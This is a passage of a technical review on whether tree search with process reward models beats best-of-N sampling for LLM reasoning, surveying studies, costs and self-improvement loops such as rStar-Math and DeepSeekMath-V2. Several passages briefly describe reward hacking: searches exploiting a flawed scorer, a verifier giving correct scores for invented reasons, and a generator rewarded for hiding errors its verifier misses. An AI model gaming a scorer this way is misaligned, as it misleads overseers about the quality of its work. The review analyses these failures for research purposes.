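Tree search may not be worthwhile even with a reliable scorer. It also requires a program to manage the branches, a scorer that can rate unfinished work, and users who are willing to wait. Best-of-N and longer chains of thought need none of these. If either reaches the same accuracy with the same compute, tree search only adds complexity. DeepSeek gave up its tree search without publishing measurements, so the evidence has to come from other groups.

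### Counting the cost

Suppose a solution has ten steps of 50 tokens each. The table compares three methods, each limited to 16 solutions. The MCTS here completes a solution in every simulation and scores only the finished text.

| | Best-of-16 | Beam search, 16 candidates per step | MCTS, 16 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens the policy writes | 8,000 | 8,000 | up to 8,000 |
| Ratings by the scorer | 16 | 160 | 16 |
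| Tokens the scorer reads | 8,000 | 44,000 | 8,000 |
| Tokens written one after another | 500 | 500, with a pause after each step | up to 8,000 |

The policy generates about the same amount of text with each method. Beam search requires the scorer to process much more text, because every solution is scored again after each new step. Storing the scorer's earlier computation avoids most of this extra processing. MCTS takes the longest, because where each simulation starts depends on the results of earlier ones.

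In *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran some simulations in parallel and stopped searches that looked unlikely to succeed. The slowest 1% of requests finished up to 2.83 times sooner than with ordinary Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), with no loss of accuracy. In their tests, MCTS also generated fewer tokens than beam search and was slightly more accurate. The relative cost of the two methods therefore depends heavily on how they are implemented.

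Snell and colleagues count one complete solution as one generation. Beam search with 16 candidates per step counts as 16 generations, the same as best-of-16. Generating three extra lookahead steps before each rating raises the count to 16 × 4 = 64. This is a reasonable count of the policy's tokens, but it leaves out the scorer's compute.

Snell and colleagues got their best results by choosing the search method according to how hard a problem was for the policy. With this choice, 16 generations did nearly as well as best-of-64. But the count of 16 leaves out the 2,048 solutions they sampled per problem to estimate its difficulty, far more than the 48 generations saved. They acknowledge the omission and suggest that a practical system could use the same samples to estimate difficulty and to search for an answer.

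Some studies make search look good by omitting simple baselines. *PRISM-MCTS* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds a shared memory of good and bad steps to MCTS. It introduces two efficiency measures, the number of trajectories and the depth of the tree, but neither counts the tokens used by the policy, the scorer and the memory. Its main results include no best-of-N or majority vote. With GPT-4.1-mini, the method solved 53.3% of AIME 2025 problems, compared with 48.7% without search. A majority vote over a few ordinary answers might have achieved the same gain. An earlier tree search in the same comparison solved only 20%, so adding search can also make a model much less accurate.

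### Early hopes for step scores

Lightman and colleagues gave good reason to think that scoring individual steps would help. Their largest PRM, choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, solved 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. It beat both an outcome-trained reward model and a majority vote at every number of solutions, and its lead grew as that number increased. On recent science and mathematics exams, choosing among 100 solutions per question solved 72.9% of the questions with the PRM, 63.8% with the outcome-trained model and 61.3% with a majority vote.

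The two large scorers had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues also trained small scorers on the same set of solutions. Labels for each step again worked better than labels for the result. All of these tests used the PRM to rank finished solutions, so they show that step labels can produce a better scorer for best-of-N, but not whether the same scorer could guide a tree search.

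Snell and colleagues tested that directly, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 model on the same 500 problems. They first trained a PRM on the labels from Lightman and colleagues, but even best-of-N could easily exploit it, probably because the labels described a different model's solutions. They then trained a PRM on their own policy's success rates.

With this PRM, beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets. Its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256 generations, and it often fell behind. Lookahead search was usually worst at the same budget, even though it gave the scorer more text to judge. Results also depended on the difficulty of the problem:

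- On the easiest two-fifths of the problems, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not.
- On the next two-fifths, beam search consistently beat best-of-N.
- On the hardest fifth, no method made much progress.

Snell and colleagues think the scorer is already mostly right about easy problems, so more intensive search mainly amplifies its remaining mistakes. Some of the solutions beam search preferred ended in repetitive steps with no content, and others were only one or two steps long. This is the overoptimisation described earlier. On harder problems, the policy seldom writes a correct solution unaided, so the benefit of guidance outweighs the errors it introduces.

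They also tried using the tokens in sequence, which is closer to a long chain of thought. They trained the policy to revise its own answers, and a series of revisions did slightly better than the same number of independent answers. On easy problems, using the whole budget for revisions worked best, while hard problems needed a mix of independent answers and revisions. The system still needed a scorer or a vote to choose among the revisions, because the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones.

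### Twenty-three benchmarks, one model and its PRM

The most detailed negative result comes from Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with a PRM of the same size built for it. Their 23 benchmarks ranged from primary-school arithmetic to olympiad problems. The table gives the mean accuracy over the benchmarks and the total tokens generated.

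| Method | Accuracy | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 82 |
| Majority vote over 8 solutions | 71.4% | 82 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 187 |
| Greedy search, adaptive number of candidates | 71.4% | 143 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 71.9% | 210 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

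Beam search and MCTS did not differ significantly from best-of-8 in accuracy, but beam search used 2.6 times as many tokens and MCTS about 11 times as many. At least one of the eight samples was correct on 79.8% of the problems, so a perfect scorer could have raised best-of-8 accuracy by 7 percentage points without any search.

Best-first search always extends the highest-rated unfinished solution anywhere in the tree. It often jumped back to a highly rated early step, and only 53% of its searches ended in a finished answer. Its poor result is therefore partly due to the search rule.

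The adaptive method was Cinquin and colleagues' own. It decides how many candidates to sample at each step by comparing the likely improvement with a cost c. If m is the best score so far and f the score of the next candidate, the method samples again when

E[ max(0, f − m) ] > c.

Suppose the best score so far is 0.8, and a new candidate has a 20% chance of scoring 0.9 and otherwise scores below 0.8. The expected improvement is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the method stops if c is 0.05 and continues if c is 0.01. This stopping rule is the best one if the scores are true values and the method has estimated their spread correctly. In the experiment, the method did significantly worse than best-of-8, which suggests that the scores were not true values.

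Some results favor MCTS more than the averages suggest. On one benchmark of science and engineering questions, MCTS scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Over the other 22 benchmarks, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%. On the AIME contests of 2024 and 2025, MCTS solved 26.7% and 23.3% of the problems, compared with 16.7% and 13.3% for best-of-8, a difference of only three problems out of 30 in each contest. MCTS also solved one more problem in each contest than the eight samples did between them, so it found solutions that they missed. But MCTS used enough tokens overall for about 87 independent solutions per problem, and Cinquin and colleagues did not test best-of-87.

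Greedy search with six candidates used the fewest tokens of any search in the table. It used about a third fewer than best-of-8 and scored only 1.1 points lower. A fair comparison would have been with best-of-5 or best-of-6, which use a similar number of tokens and might also have scored about a point below best-of-8. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that the larger searches wasted tokens, but it doesn't settle whether a small search can match best-of-N with the same number of tokens.

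### Why a tree suffers more from a weak scorer

Cinquin and colleagues also measured how well the PRM's score at each step predicted whether the final answer would be correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Since the average solution had fewer than ten steps, the lower figure describes the early steps of longer-than-average solutions.

Best-of-N uses the scorer once, at the end of each solution, where its ratings are most accurate, while beam search uses it throughout, including at the early steps where its ratings are least accurate. The scorer's errors can therefore add up over a solution, as a world model's errors do over a long plan. For example, if a greedy search must choose between a good step and a fatal one ten times, a scorer that is right 95% of the time has about a 60% chance of picking the good step every time. In practice,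 though, a policy can often recover from a poor step.

This also explains why MCTS did better than best-first search. The version that Cinquin and colleagues tested completed each solution before scoring it, so it used only the more reliable final scores, but completing the solutions took more tokens.

Some of the fall in correlation would occur even with a perfect value function. Many solutions to the algebra problem begin by calling the numerator x, and some later go wrong, so a score for that first line can't separate the correct solutions from the incorrect ones. The greedy search results are better evidence of a fault in the PRM. With a perfect scorer, choosing among 20 candidates at each step should work at least as well as choosing among six. Here, the extra candidates more than tripled the number of tokens and didn't improve accuracy.

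The PRM's scores also predicted correctness better on GSM8K and MATH, the two benchmarks it was trained on, than on the other 21. The study covers only one policy and one PRM, though Cinquin and colleagues expect similar results from other PRMs with the same weaknesses.

### Studies in which search won

Chen, Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (AAAI 2026). They trained PRMs with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and compared search methods on mathematics problems. As the budget grew, MCTS performed best, followed by beam search, best-of-N and majority voting. When they limited running time instead, best-of-N performed best under short limits, but MCTS overtook it when given enough time.

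The scorers in this study may have been unusually good. The team labeled steps automatically and kept only examples where several language models agreed on the first error. In best-of-N tests, a PRM trained on these labels beat PRMs trained on either of the two older collections they came from.

It is harder to judge whether the methods used equal computation, because the paper plots accuracy against an average "generation budget" per question without defining the unit. If a 72-billion-parameter PRM rates the steps of a 7-billion-parameter policy, the PRM needs about ten times as much computation to read a token as the policy needs to write one, so a count of generations could miss most of the computation. The comparison by running time is more informative because it includes the time spent on scoring. It supports MCTS when users can wait longer for an answer and best-of-N when they can't.

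Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, examined why larger searches sometimes do worse. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (2023) on GSM8K and the game of making 24 from four numbers, and trained a value function on the model's solutions. Standard AlphaZero-style MCTS improved up to a medium budget and then got worse. The search kept returning to a few branches, and because it chose the most visited step, it passed over better steps that it had hardly tried.

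Their method, ReSCALE, divides the simulations more evenly at the root. Suppose it has eight possible next steps and 24 simulations:

1. It gives each of the eight steps one simulation and drops the worse half.
2. It gives each of the remaining four steps two simulations and again drops the worse half.
3. It gives each of the last two steps four simulations and keeps the better one.

Each round uses eight simulations, so the strongest candidates get the most but every candidate gets some. ReSCALE also adds random noise when it first ranks the steps, so the policy's most probable steps don't always come first. The table shows accuracy at each budget, averaged over several settings.

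| Budget | GSM8K tokens | Standard MCTS | ReSCALE | Game of 24 tokens | Standard MCTS | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% | 200–2,000 | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% | 85.3% |

In a separate test on GSM8K, ReSCALE scored 60.1%. Removing the elimination rounds lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7. The policy and the value function stayed the same, so a bad search rule can cause part of the decline that people might otherwise blame on the value function.

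Best-of-32 scored 53.4% on GSM8K with 3,500 tokens and 54.1% on the game of 24 with 2,500. Even the small searches scored higher with fewer tokens, which is evidence for guided search, at least when counting only the policy's tokens. The evidence for larger searches is weaker. Ugadiarov and colleagues did not run best-of-N with more than 32 samples, and 17,000 tokens would be enough for about 155. On GSM8K, going from the medium to the large budget more than doubled the tokens but improved ReSCALE's score by only half a point, less than the variation between settings. The game of 24 also has an exact check, whether the expression equals 24, and best-of-N with that check would have been a much stronger baseline than best-of-N with a learned value function.

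Current reasoning models write long chains of thought that have no obvious steps, unlike solutions to GSM8K problems or the game of 24. For *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a value function on 2.5 million chains of reasoning to predict success from any point in the text, so they didn't have to define a step. Their search generates several versions of a long block of text, continues from those with the highest predicted success, and takes a weighted vote over the final answers. On competition mathematics with small DeepSeek models, it beat best-of-N and majority voting, and needed less computation than majority voting to reach the same accuracy.

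This result is more relevant to the question than the others because it concerns models that already search in their own text. It suggests that outside guidance can still help them. But training the value function first requires generating data, which is worthwhile only if many later searches use the same value function.

### How accurate the scores must be

In theory, a good enough scorer makes guided search far more efficient than independent sampling. Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026), in *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, consider a problem that needs n correct steps in a row. The policy gets each step right half the time, and a wrong step leads to a dead end. An independent attempt succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is about one in a thousand for ten steps and one in a million for twenty. A search with an exact scorer can keep each correct step and retry each wrong one, so it generates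 2n steps on average, or 20 for a ten-step problem and 40 for a twenty-step one.

Azarmehr and colleagues prove that the best search with exact scores needs no large tree. It keeps the most promising state found so far, samples continuations until one is better, then moves there and repeats. Greedy search with a PRM works in much the same way, which makes its failure to beat best-of-8 in Cinquin and colleagues' experiment more informative.

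The advantage can vanish when the scores are wrong. Azarmehr and colleagues prove that if an adversary chooses the errors, every algorithm can need exponentially many steps, even when the scores are within a fixed percentage of the truth. If the errors are random and independent, the search can stay efficient by averaging repeated ratings of the same state. A PRM is somewhere between these cases. No adversary chooses its errors, but rating the same text again normally gives the same score, so averaging doesn't remove them.

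Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, directly measured the effect of scorer accuracy. They compared tree search with choosing the best of a few complete programs, using a 13-billion-parameter model that wrote database queries and short programs to solve school mathematics problems. To vary only the scorer's accuracy, they built artificial scorers that had access to the right answer but reversed their score in a chosen share of cases.

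Tree search did worse than the simpler method when the scorer was right 80% of the time or less. At 90%, tree search improved sharply and did better than the simpler method. It was also at least 10 to 20 times slower, mainly because it completed many programs to rate each step.

Part of the reason may be that this search rated each step by the highest score among its completions. If a bad step has five completions and all of them are wrong, an 80% accurate scorer has a 67% chance of overrating at least one. That chance falls to 41% at 90% accuracy and to 5% at 99%.

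Real scorers were mostly not accurate enough for tree search. Given a correct and an incorrect program, GPT-4-Turbo ranked the correct one higher 94% of the time in mathematics but only 76% of the time for database queries. The 13-billion-parameter model that wrote the programs did so 62% of the time in mathematics and between 49% and 58% of the time for queries, where guessing would give 50%. Showing the scorers the result of running a program made them considerably more accurate, but tree search still performed barely better than choosing among complete programs.

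The 90% threshold is only a rough guide. The artificial errors were random, whereas a learned scorer tends to repeat the same mistake on similar text, so it might need to be more than 90% accurate. Better search rules such as ReSCALE's might lower the requirement. The models are also old, and current ones are much better at evaluating programs and mathematics.

Differences in scorer quality still plausibly explain most of the disagreement. Ugadiarov and colleagues trained their value function on the same policy and the same two tasks they tested it on. Wang and Zhou's team trained theirs for long reasoning. Cinquin and colleagues used a PRM trained on only two of their 23 benchmarks. On those two, MCTS scored slightly higher than best-of-8, 96.7% to 96.4% on GSM8K and 89.1% to 88.2% on MATH, though it needed far more tokens overall. The studies also differ in their policies, search rules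 and ways of counting cost, and only Chen, White and colleagues isolated the effect of scorer quality, using artificial scorers.

Broader comparisons give similar results. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that the best method depends heavily on the policy, the PRM and the difficulty of the problem. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared methods under identical conditions, generating more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters, and found that no single method was best in every case. A developer therefore has good reason to start with best-of-N or a vote, and to add tree search only after measuring an improvement with the policy and scorer they will actually use.

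### A search system and larger models on ARC-AGI-2

Results from early 2026 on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark show how hard it can be to separate the benefit of search from the strength of the model inside it. The benchmark consists of visual puzzles that require the solver to infer a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and apply it to a new grid. In early February, a system by Johan Land took the lead with 72.9% at about $39 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. The system relied mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose Pro version had scored about 54%. It produced many candidate answers using different approaches and had language models judge them.

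The elaborate system's lead lasted less than two weeks. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% at about $14 per puzzle, and soon afterwards Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% at about $1, slightly better than the elaborate system for about a fortieth of the price. This fits Snell and colleagues' finding that extra training compute helped more than extra test-time compute on the hardest questions.

The contest is good evidence that a search built around one model can lose its advantage quickly when a better model appears, but it is much weaker evidence about tree search. Land's judges chose among finished answers, which is closer to best-of-N than to a search guided step by step. The puzzles also allow a partial exact check, since a program that encodes a proposed rule must reproduce the example grids. Deep Think itself explores several solutions in parallel, with a selection method that Google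 has not disclosed, so one search system may have overtaken another.

The prices don't include training either, and Google's training cost far more than Land's system. A useful experiment would run the same search with Gemini 3.1 Pro and compare the result with a majority vote over as many of the model's answers as the same money buys.

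## Can search keep improving the network that guides it outside games?

The comparisons of tree search with best-of-N mostly kept the policy and the scorer fixed, so searching on one problem did not improve later searches. AlphaZero trained its network on the results of its searches, so the next search started from a better network. If the same loop works in mathematics or programming, tree search could be worth the compute during training even where best-of-N does equally well at test time. DeepSeek could not get such a loop to work for R1, but other groups have run one for a few rounds, mostly on mathematics problems with known answers.

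### What the loop needs

A loop in which search keeps improving the network that guides it needs a way to score unfinished text, searches that find better answers than sampling does, and an outside signal that corrects the scorer.

The second requirement is easy to overlook because a much simpler loop, with no search tree, can also improve the policy. The policy samples many solutions, a program keeps those with the correct final answer, and training makes the policy more likely to write them. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, 16 samples include at least one correct solution 81% of the time, so filtering already supplies plenty of training data. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, that chance falls to 1.6%. A fair test of search compares it with filtering on problems like the second one.

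Without an outside signal, the scorer's own scores determine its training data, and the loop can drift away from correct answers. If the policy solves a problem once in 100 attempts, the earlier checker that passes 5% of wrong answers will accept a set of solutions that is 83% wrong, and the next policy will be trained to write more like them. As in outcome RL, the loop can also stall once the policy solves each remaining problem either every time or never.

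### Step labels without people

A scorer for unfinished solutions needs labels for single steps, and human labels are expensive. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, replaced the people with repeated attempts, as Snell and colleagues did for their PRM. The policy continues from a step several times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The label is

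c = (continuations that end correctly) / (all continuations).

If 6 of 8 continuations end correctly, the step scores 0.75. This is a rough estimate, since a step with a true success rate of 0.5 gets 6 or more out of 8 about 14% of the time.

A wrong step can also score well. Suppose a solution to the algebra problem contains the line 5x = 6x − 7, which should end in 14. In six of eight continuations, the policy reaches x = 7, substitutes it, notices the mistake and corrects the answer to 14. The faulty line then scores 0.75. On hard problems, a correct step can score 0. If the policy finishes a problem correctly only 10% of the time from a correct step, there is a 43% chance that all eight continuations fail. The label estimates the value of a step for this policy, which is more useful for guiding a search than for finding errors in reasoning.

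Luo and colleagues' method, OmegaPRM, reduces the number of continuations by looking only for the first error in a wrong solution. For a solution with 16 steps, OmegaPRM runs eight continuations from the middle. If any of them succeeds, it assumes the first half is sound and looks in the second half. Otherwise, it looks in the first. Four such tests find the error with 32 continuations, while testing every step would take 128. The method depends on each test correctly labeling the steps before it. If a continuation succeeds by repairing an earlier mistake, the search moves to the wrong half.

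OmegaPRM also stores all continuations in a tree and reuses them. It prioritizes wrong solutions that pass through high-scoring steps, because these contain mistakes that the policy could have avoided. With the same compute, it produced 15 million labels, while testing every step produced 200,000.

The resulting PRM helped only a little. A version of Gemini Pro solved 51% of 500 MATH problems when it gave one answer to each, and 69.4% when the PRM weighted a vote over 64 answers. An ordinary majority vote over 64 answers reached 67.2%, so the PRM accounts for about 2 of the 18 points gained. A PRM trained on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues reached 67.6%, though those labels were for another model's solutions. On a small test set, the best version of the new PRM classified 70.1% of steps correctly. Chen, White and colleagues found that tree search needed a scorer with an accuracy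 of about 90%, although they tested it differently.

OmegaPRM improves only the scorer. Luo and colleagues did not train the policy on the results of the search, and they note that the method needs a known answer for every question.

### Training the policy and the scorer together

In *ReST-MCTS*, Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024) used search results to train both the policy and the scorer that guide the search. In each round, the two models guide a tree search on problems with known answers. The policy then trains on the solutions that reached the right answer, and the scorer trains on the steps in the tree.

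Their label measures progress as well as correctness. A partial solution starts with a value of 0, and step k changes the previous value v by

± (1 − v) / (m + 1),

where m is the number of steps still needed. The sign is positive if some path in the tree leads from the step to the correct answer, and negative otherwise. In a correct four-step solution, the values are 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1. If the third step is wrong, two steps are still needed, so the value falls from 0.50 to 0.50 − 0.50/3 = 0.33. A true but useless line such as "2/5 is the same as 4/10" doesn't reduce the number of steps still needed, so it earns less than one that brings the solution closer to its end.

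Zhang and colleagues ran two rounds with three small models. The last column of the table gives the second-round result of a method that only samples solutions and keeps the correct ones. The average covers a set of graduate-level science questions, a set of hard Chinese exam questions, and MATH.

| Model and test | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Filtering only, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 20.8% | 31.4% | 34.3% | 33.5% |
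| Llama 3 8B, average | 24.8% | 27.6% | 29.0% | 26.8% |
| Mistral 7B, MATH | 29.3% | 31.1% | 24.4% | 23.9% |
| Mistral 7B, average | 22.3% | 24.8% | 26.5% | 24.2% |
| SciGLM 6B, MATH | 25.2% | 24.9% | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| SciGLM 6B, average | 33.6% | 33.8% | 35.9% | 33.3% |

The averages rose in both rounds for all three models and ended 2 to 3 points above filtering, which suggests that the search helped. But two of the three models ended with lower MATH scores than they had at the start, even though most of the training problems were mathematical.

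Some of the improvement in the averages may have little to do with reasoning. Mistral's score on the Chinese exam questions rose from 10% to 26%. These questions have four options, so 10% is far below the 25% expected from guessing, and the model may mainly have learned to give its answer in the expected form. The original Llama model averaged 29.0% when shown a few worked examples, the same as after two rounds of training.

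The scorer itself seems to have improved. On MATH, with equal numbers of tokens, the scorer from the first round did not consistently beat a majority vote. After further training, the method reached 48.5%, compared with 42.5% for the vote.

### Four rounds of rStar-Math

The largest reported gains come from Microsoft's *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trained small models for four rounds on 747,000 mathematics problems with known answers. It used small models partly because they can run many searches on modest hardware, such as four A100 graphics cards.

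The policy writes each step twice, once in words and once as Python code. The search discards any step whose code doesn't run. This removes some nonsense, but the test is weak, because a program that misreads the denominator in the algebra problem as 3(x − 7) still runs.

During the search, each visit that ends in a correct answer adds 1 to the total of every step on its path, and each wrong answer subtracts 1. A step with six successes and two failures therefore gets an average of (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. Guan and colleagues consider these averages too noisy to use as exact targets for a scorer. They use them only to pick the two best and two worst candidates for the next step, and then train the scorer to rank the good ones higher. For a good step with score r⁺ and a bad one with score r⁻, the loss is

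−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two steps have equal scores and falls to 0.13 when the good step scores 2 higher. The scorer doesn't have to learn whether a step's value is 0.5 or 0.6, so small errors in the averages matter less.

The scorer did not guide the search in the first two rounds, because it did not yet exist or was not accurate enough. From the third round on, it gave each new step an initial score, which later results could correct. Every finished solution used in training was still graded against the known answer, so a scoring error could waste part of a search but could not add a solution with a wrong final answer to the training data. AlphaProof divides the work in much the same way, with its network guiding the search and Lean checking the proofs.

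| Model | MATH, original model | MATH, after four rounds, with search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.8% | 90.0% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 41.4% | 86.4% |

OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from late 2024, scored 85.5%. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter system solved 53.3% of the problems, compared with 44.6% for o1-preview.

The Qwen model's 31-point gain includes the effects of several changes, so it doesn't show how much the model learned from search. The first score is for the original model answering alone, and the second is for a retrained policy with a scorer and a test-time search that produced 64 solutions per problem. Some of the gain must come from training on a very large set of problems, and some from the code filter. A wide search at test time wasn't essential, since eight solutions per problem already gave 89.4%. To isolate the effect of the tree, one would have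 to train the same model on the same problems for the same number of rounds, using solutions sampled and filtered without a tree.

### Search inside outcome RL

*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan et al., 2025) came closer to such a test. It started with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that had already gone through 3,000 steps of outcome RL. Those steps took about 24,000 GPU hours and raised the model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 49.5% to 61.7%, but more training of the same kind had almost stopped helping.

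DeepSearch replaces independent attempts with a tree search on problems that the model solves less than a quarter of the time. Each node of the tree is a block of up to 256 tokens with up to eight continuations. A program, not a learned scorer, checks finished answers against the known answer. If a search finds no correct answer, DeepSearch picks the wrong solution the model was most confident in and trains the model against it.

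The tree also lets DeepSearch give different steps different amounts of credit, whereas ordinary GRPO gives every part of a solution the same advantage. Each step in a correct solution gets credit in proportion to its position, with a minimum of 0.1, on the assumption that later steps are more closely tied to the result. In a solution with ten steps, the third gets 0.3 and the ninth gets 0.9.

All the figures in the next table are for the trained model answering without search.

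| Further training | GPU hours | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.70% |
| Outcome RL, 325 steps | 326 | 61.78% |
| Outcome RL, 785 steps | 789 | 62.08% |
| Outcome RL, 1,875 steps | 1,883 | 62.02% |
| DeepSearch, 50 steps | 330 | 62.95% |

DeepSearch gained about 1.2 points more than ordinary training when both started from the same model and used equal compute. The matched comparison makes this better evidence for search during training than rStar-Math's much larger gain. DeepSearch also stores correct solutions for reuse and keeps narrowing its training set to the problems that remain hard, so tree search may not account for the whole gain. The gain is also small enough that someone should repeat both training runs.

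The details of the search mattered. A first version with a simple rule for updating the scores reduced the average to 60.3%, below the starting model. A better update rule raised it to 61.4%, and finer credit for single steps and a different normalization raised it to 62.3%. The rest of the gain came from considering every node in the tree when choosing which to extend next, instead of walking down from the root each time. A team that stopped after the first version would have concluded that tree search doesn't work here, which is a reason to be careful with DeepSeek's brief report that its own attempt failed.

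Even the improved search usually failed on the hardest problems. Wu and colleagues tested it on 1,200 of them, taking about 18 minutes per tree. Correct results earned a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1. The average reward was −0.65, so about 18% of the results were correct, up from 9% with the standard way of choosing nodes. A better search can't find solutions that the policy never generates, which is also a limit for AlphaProof.

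### A verifier that learns from harder proofs

All of these loops depend on answer keys, but a proof in ordinary language has none, because the argument itself is the answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepSeek model that learns both to write proofs and to grade them.

The verifier reads a proof, lists its problems and gives it a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps or 0 for a fatal flaw. DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier model write proofs and asked mathematicians to score a sample. Training rewarded the verifier for matching the experts' scores. This left a loophole, because the verifier could give a bad proof the right score for an invented reason. The mathematicians therefore also graded the verifier's criticisms, and DeepSeek trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the problems it listed were real.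 The reward for the verifier became

(correct format) × (1 − distance from the expert's score) × (quality of the criticism).

By the meta-verifier's own measure, the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The verifier's scores stayed equally accurate.

The generator writes a proof and then grades it. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. If the verifier finds a fatal flaw, a generator that claimed its proof was perfect gets 0, and one that correctly described the flaw gets 0.24. If the verifier accepts the proof and the self-assessment matches, the generator gets 1. Reporting an error therefore gets a higher reward than hiding it if the verifier notices the error, but a generator that hides an error that the verifier misses gets the full reward.

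As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to see, so the verifier has to improve too. DeepSeek gets new labels by having the verifier review each proof many times. The meta-verifier then checks every reported problem. If it confirms enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no review finds a real problem, the proof gets a 1. DeepSeek sends unclear cases to people or drops them from the data set. The verifier then trains on these labels and learns to find problems in one attempt that previously took many.

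This works because checking a reported error is easier than finding it, and repeated attempts find errors that a single attempt misses. If each review has a 5% chance of noticing a flaw, and the reviews are independent, 64 reviews all miss it only about 4% of the time. The repeated reviews play a role similar to AlphaZero's search, which gave the network a better training target than its own initial output. But if the verifier can't recognize a flaw, more reviews won't find it, and the proof enters the training data with a perfect score. In AlphaZero, the result of each game could correct such an error.

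People supplied the first labels and helped with later ones. In the last two training iterations, the automatic procedure did all the labeling, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks. They give results only for the final model, so it isn't clear how much the model improved after human labeling stopped.

### More compute for proofs, and who graded them

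Shao and colleagues first let the model revise its proofs of 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist up to seven times. The average score rose substantially with the number of revisions, and the proofs that the model itself rated highest scored better still. But DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, and the model had been trained to satisfy that verifier and predict its scores. The test therefore can't show how much the proofs improved by a mathematician's standards.

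For the hardest problems, they used a much larger search:

1. The model writes 64 proofs and reviews each one 64 times.
2. It keeps the 64 proofs with the best average scores.
3. It pairs each of these with eight reviews, preferably ones that found problems, and writes a revised proof for each pair.
4. It repeats the selection and revision up to 16 times, or stops when a proof passes all 64 reviews.

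At the limit, this means about 8,000 revised proofs for a single problem and, if each gets 64 reviews, about half a million reviews. A learned scorer guides the search with no exact check, so this is an unusually direct test of the sceptical view.

Mathematical experts graded the best proofs from this search. The model fully solved five of six problems from the 2025 IMO, four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90. The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 reviews. On the other problems, the model could usually identify what was wrong with its own proof.

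These results are good evidence that a learned verifier can stay reliable during a very large search, at least for contest problems. But even if the verifier made no mistakes on the 20 solved problems, up to 14% of the proofs it accepts could be wrong (the upper limit at 95% confidence). All three contests also took place before the model's release, so some solutions may have been in its training data. Experts graded only the results of the full search, so it is unclear whether the proofs' true quality was still rising at the end or had already levelled off.

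### How many rounds the gains last

AlphaZero improved over hundreds of thousands of training steps. Papers on similar training loops for language models report far fewer rounds, and several of these loops show signs of slowing. *AlphaMath Almost Zero* (2024), which also trains on its own tree searches, stopped after three rounds. Each round solved more of the hard training problems. On the test problems, however, the third round improved overall accuracy only slightly, and accuracy on the easier problems fell. The search was still finding new solutions, but training on them had nearly stopped improving the policy.

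*Search-E1* (2026) reports a similar slowdown for a model that answers questions by querying a search engine, so "search" here does not mean exploring a tree. Each cycle combines outcome RL with a phase in which the model learns from its own outputs. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the third cycle improved the model less than half as much as the first.

A system can also store what it learns as text. *Empirical-MCTS* (2026) keeps a growing collection of lessons from earlier searches and rewrites its own instructions. On hard mathematics problems, the advice changed from general reminders, such as checking calculations, to guidance on particular kinds of geometry proof. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose with the number of stored lessons. Such a system can improve without further training, though a bad lesson can mislead later searches much as a bad label misleads a network.

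The final accuracy of most of the mathematics systems was measured on separate test problems with known answers, so the scorer did not determine which answers counted as correct. But checking answers can't show whether the loop has taught a model to reach them through faulty reasoning. Experts graded DeepSeek's proofs, which avoids this problem but takes too long to repeat after every round.

### Tasks without an answer key

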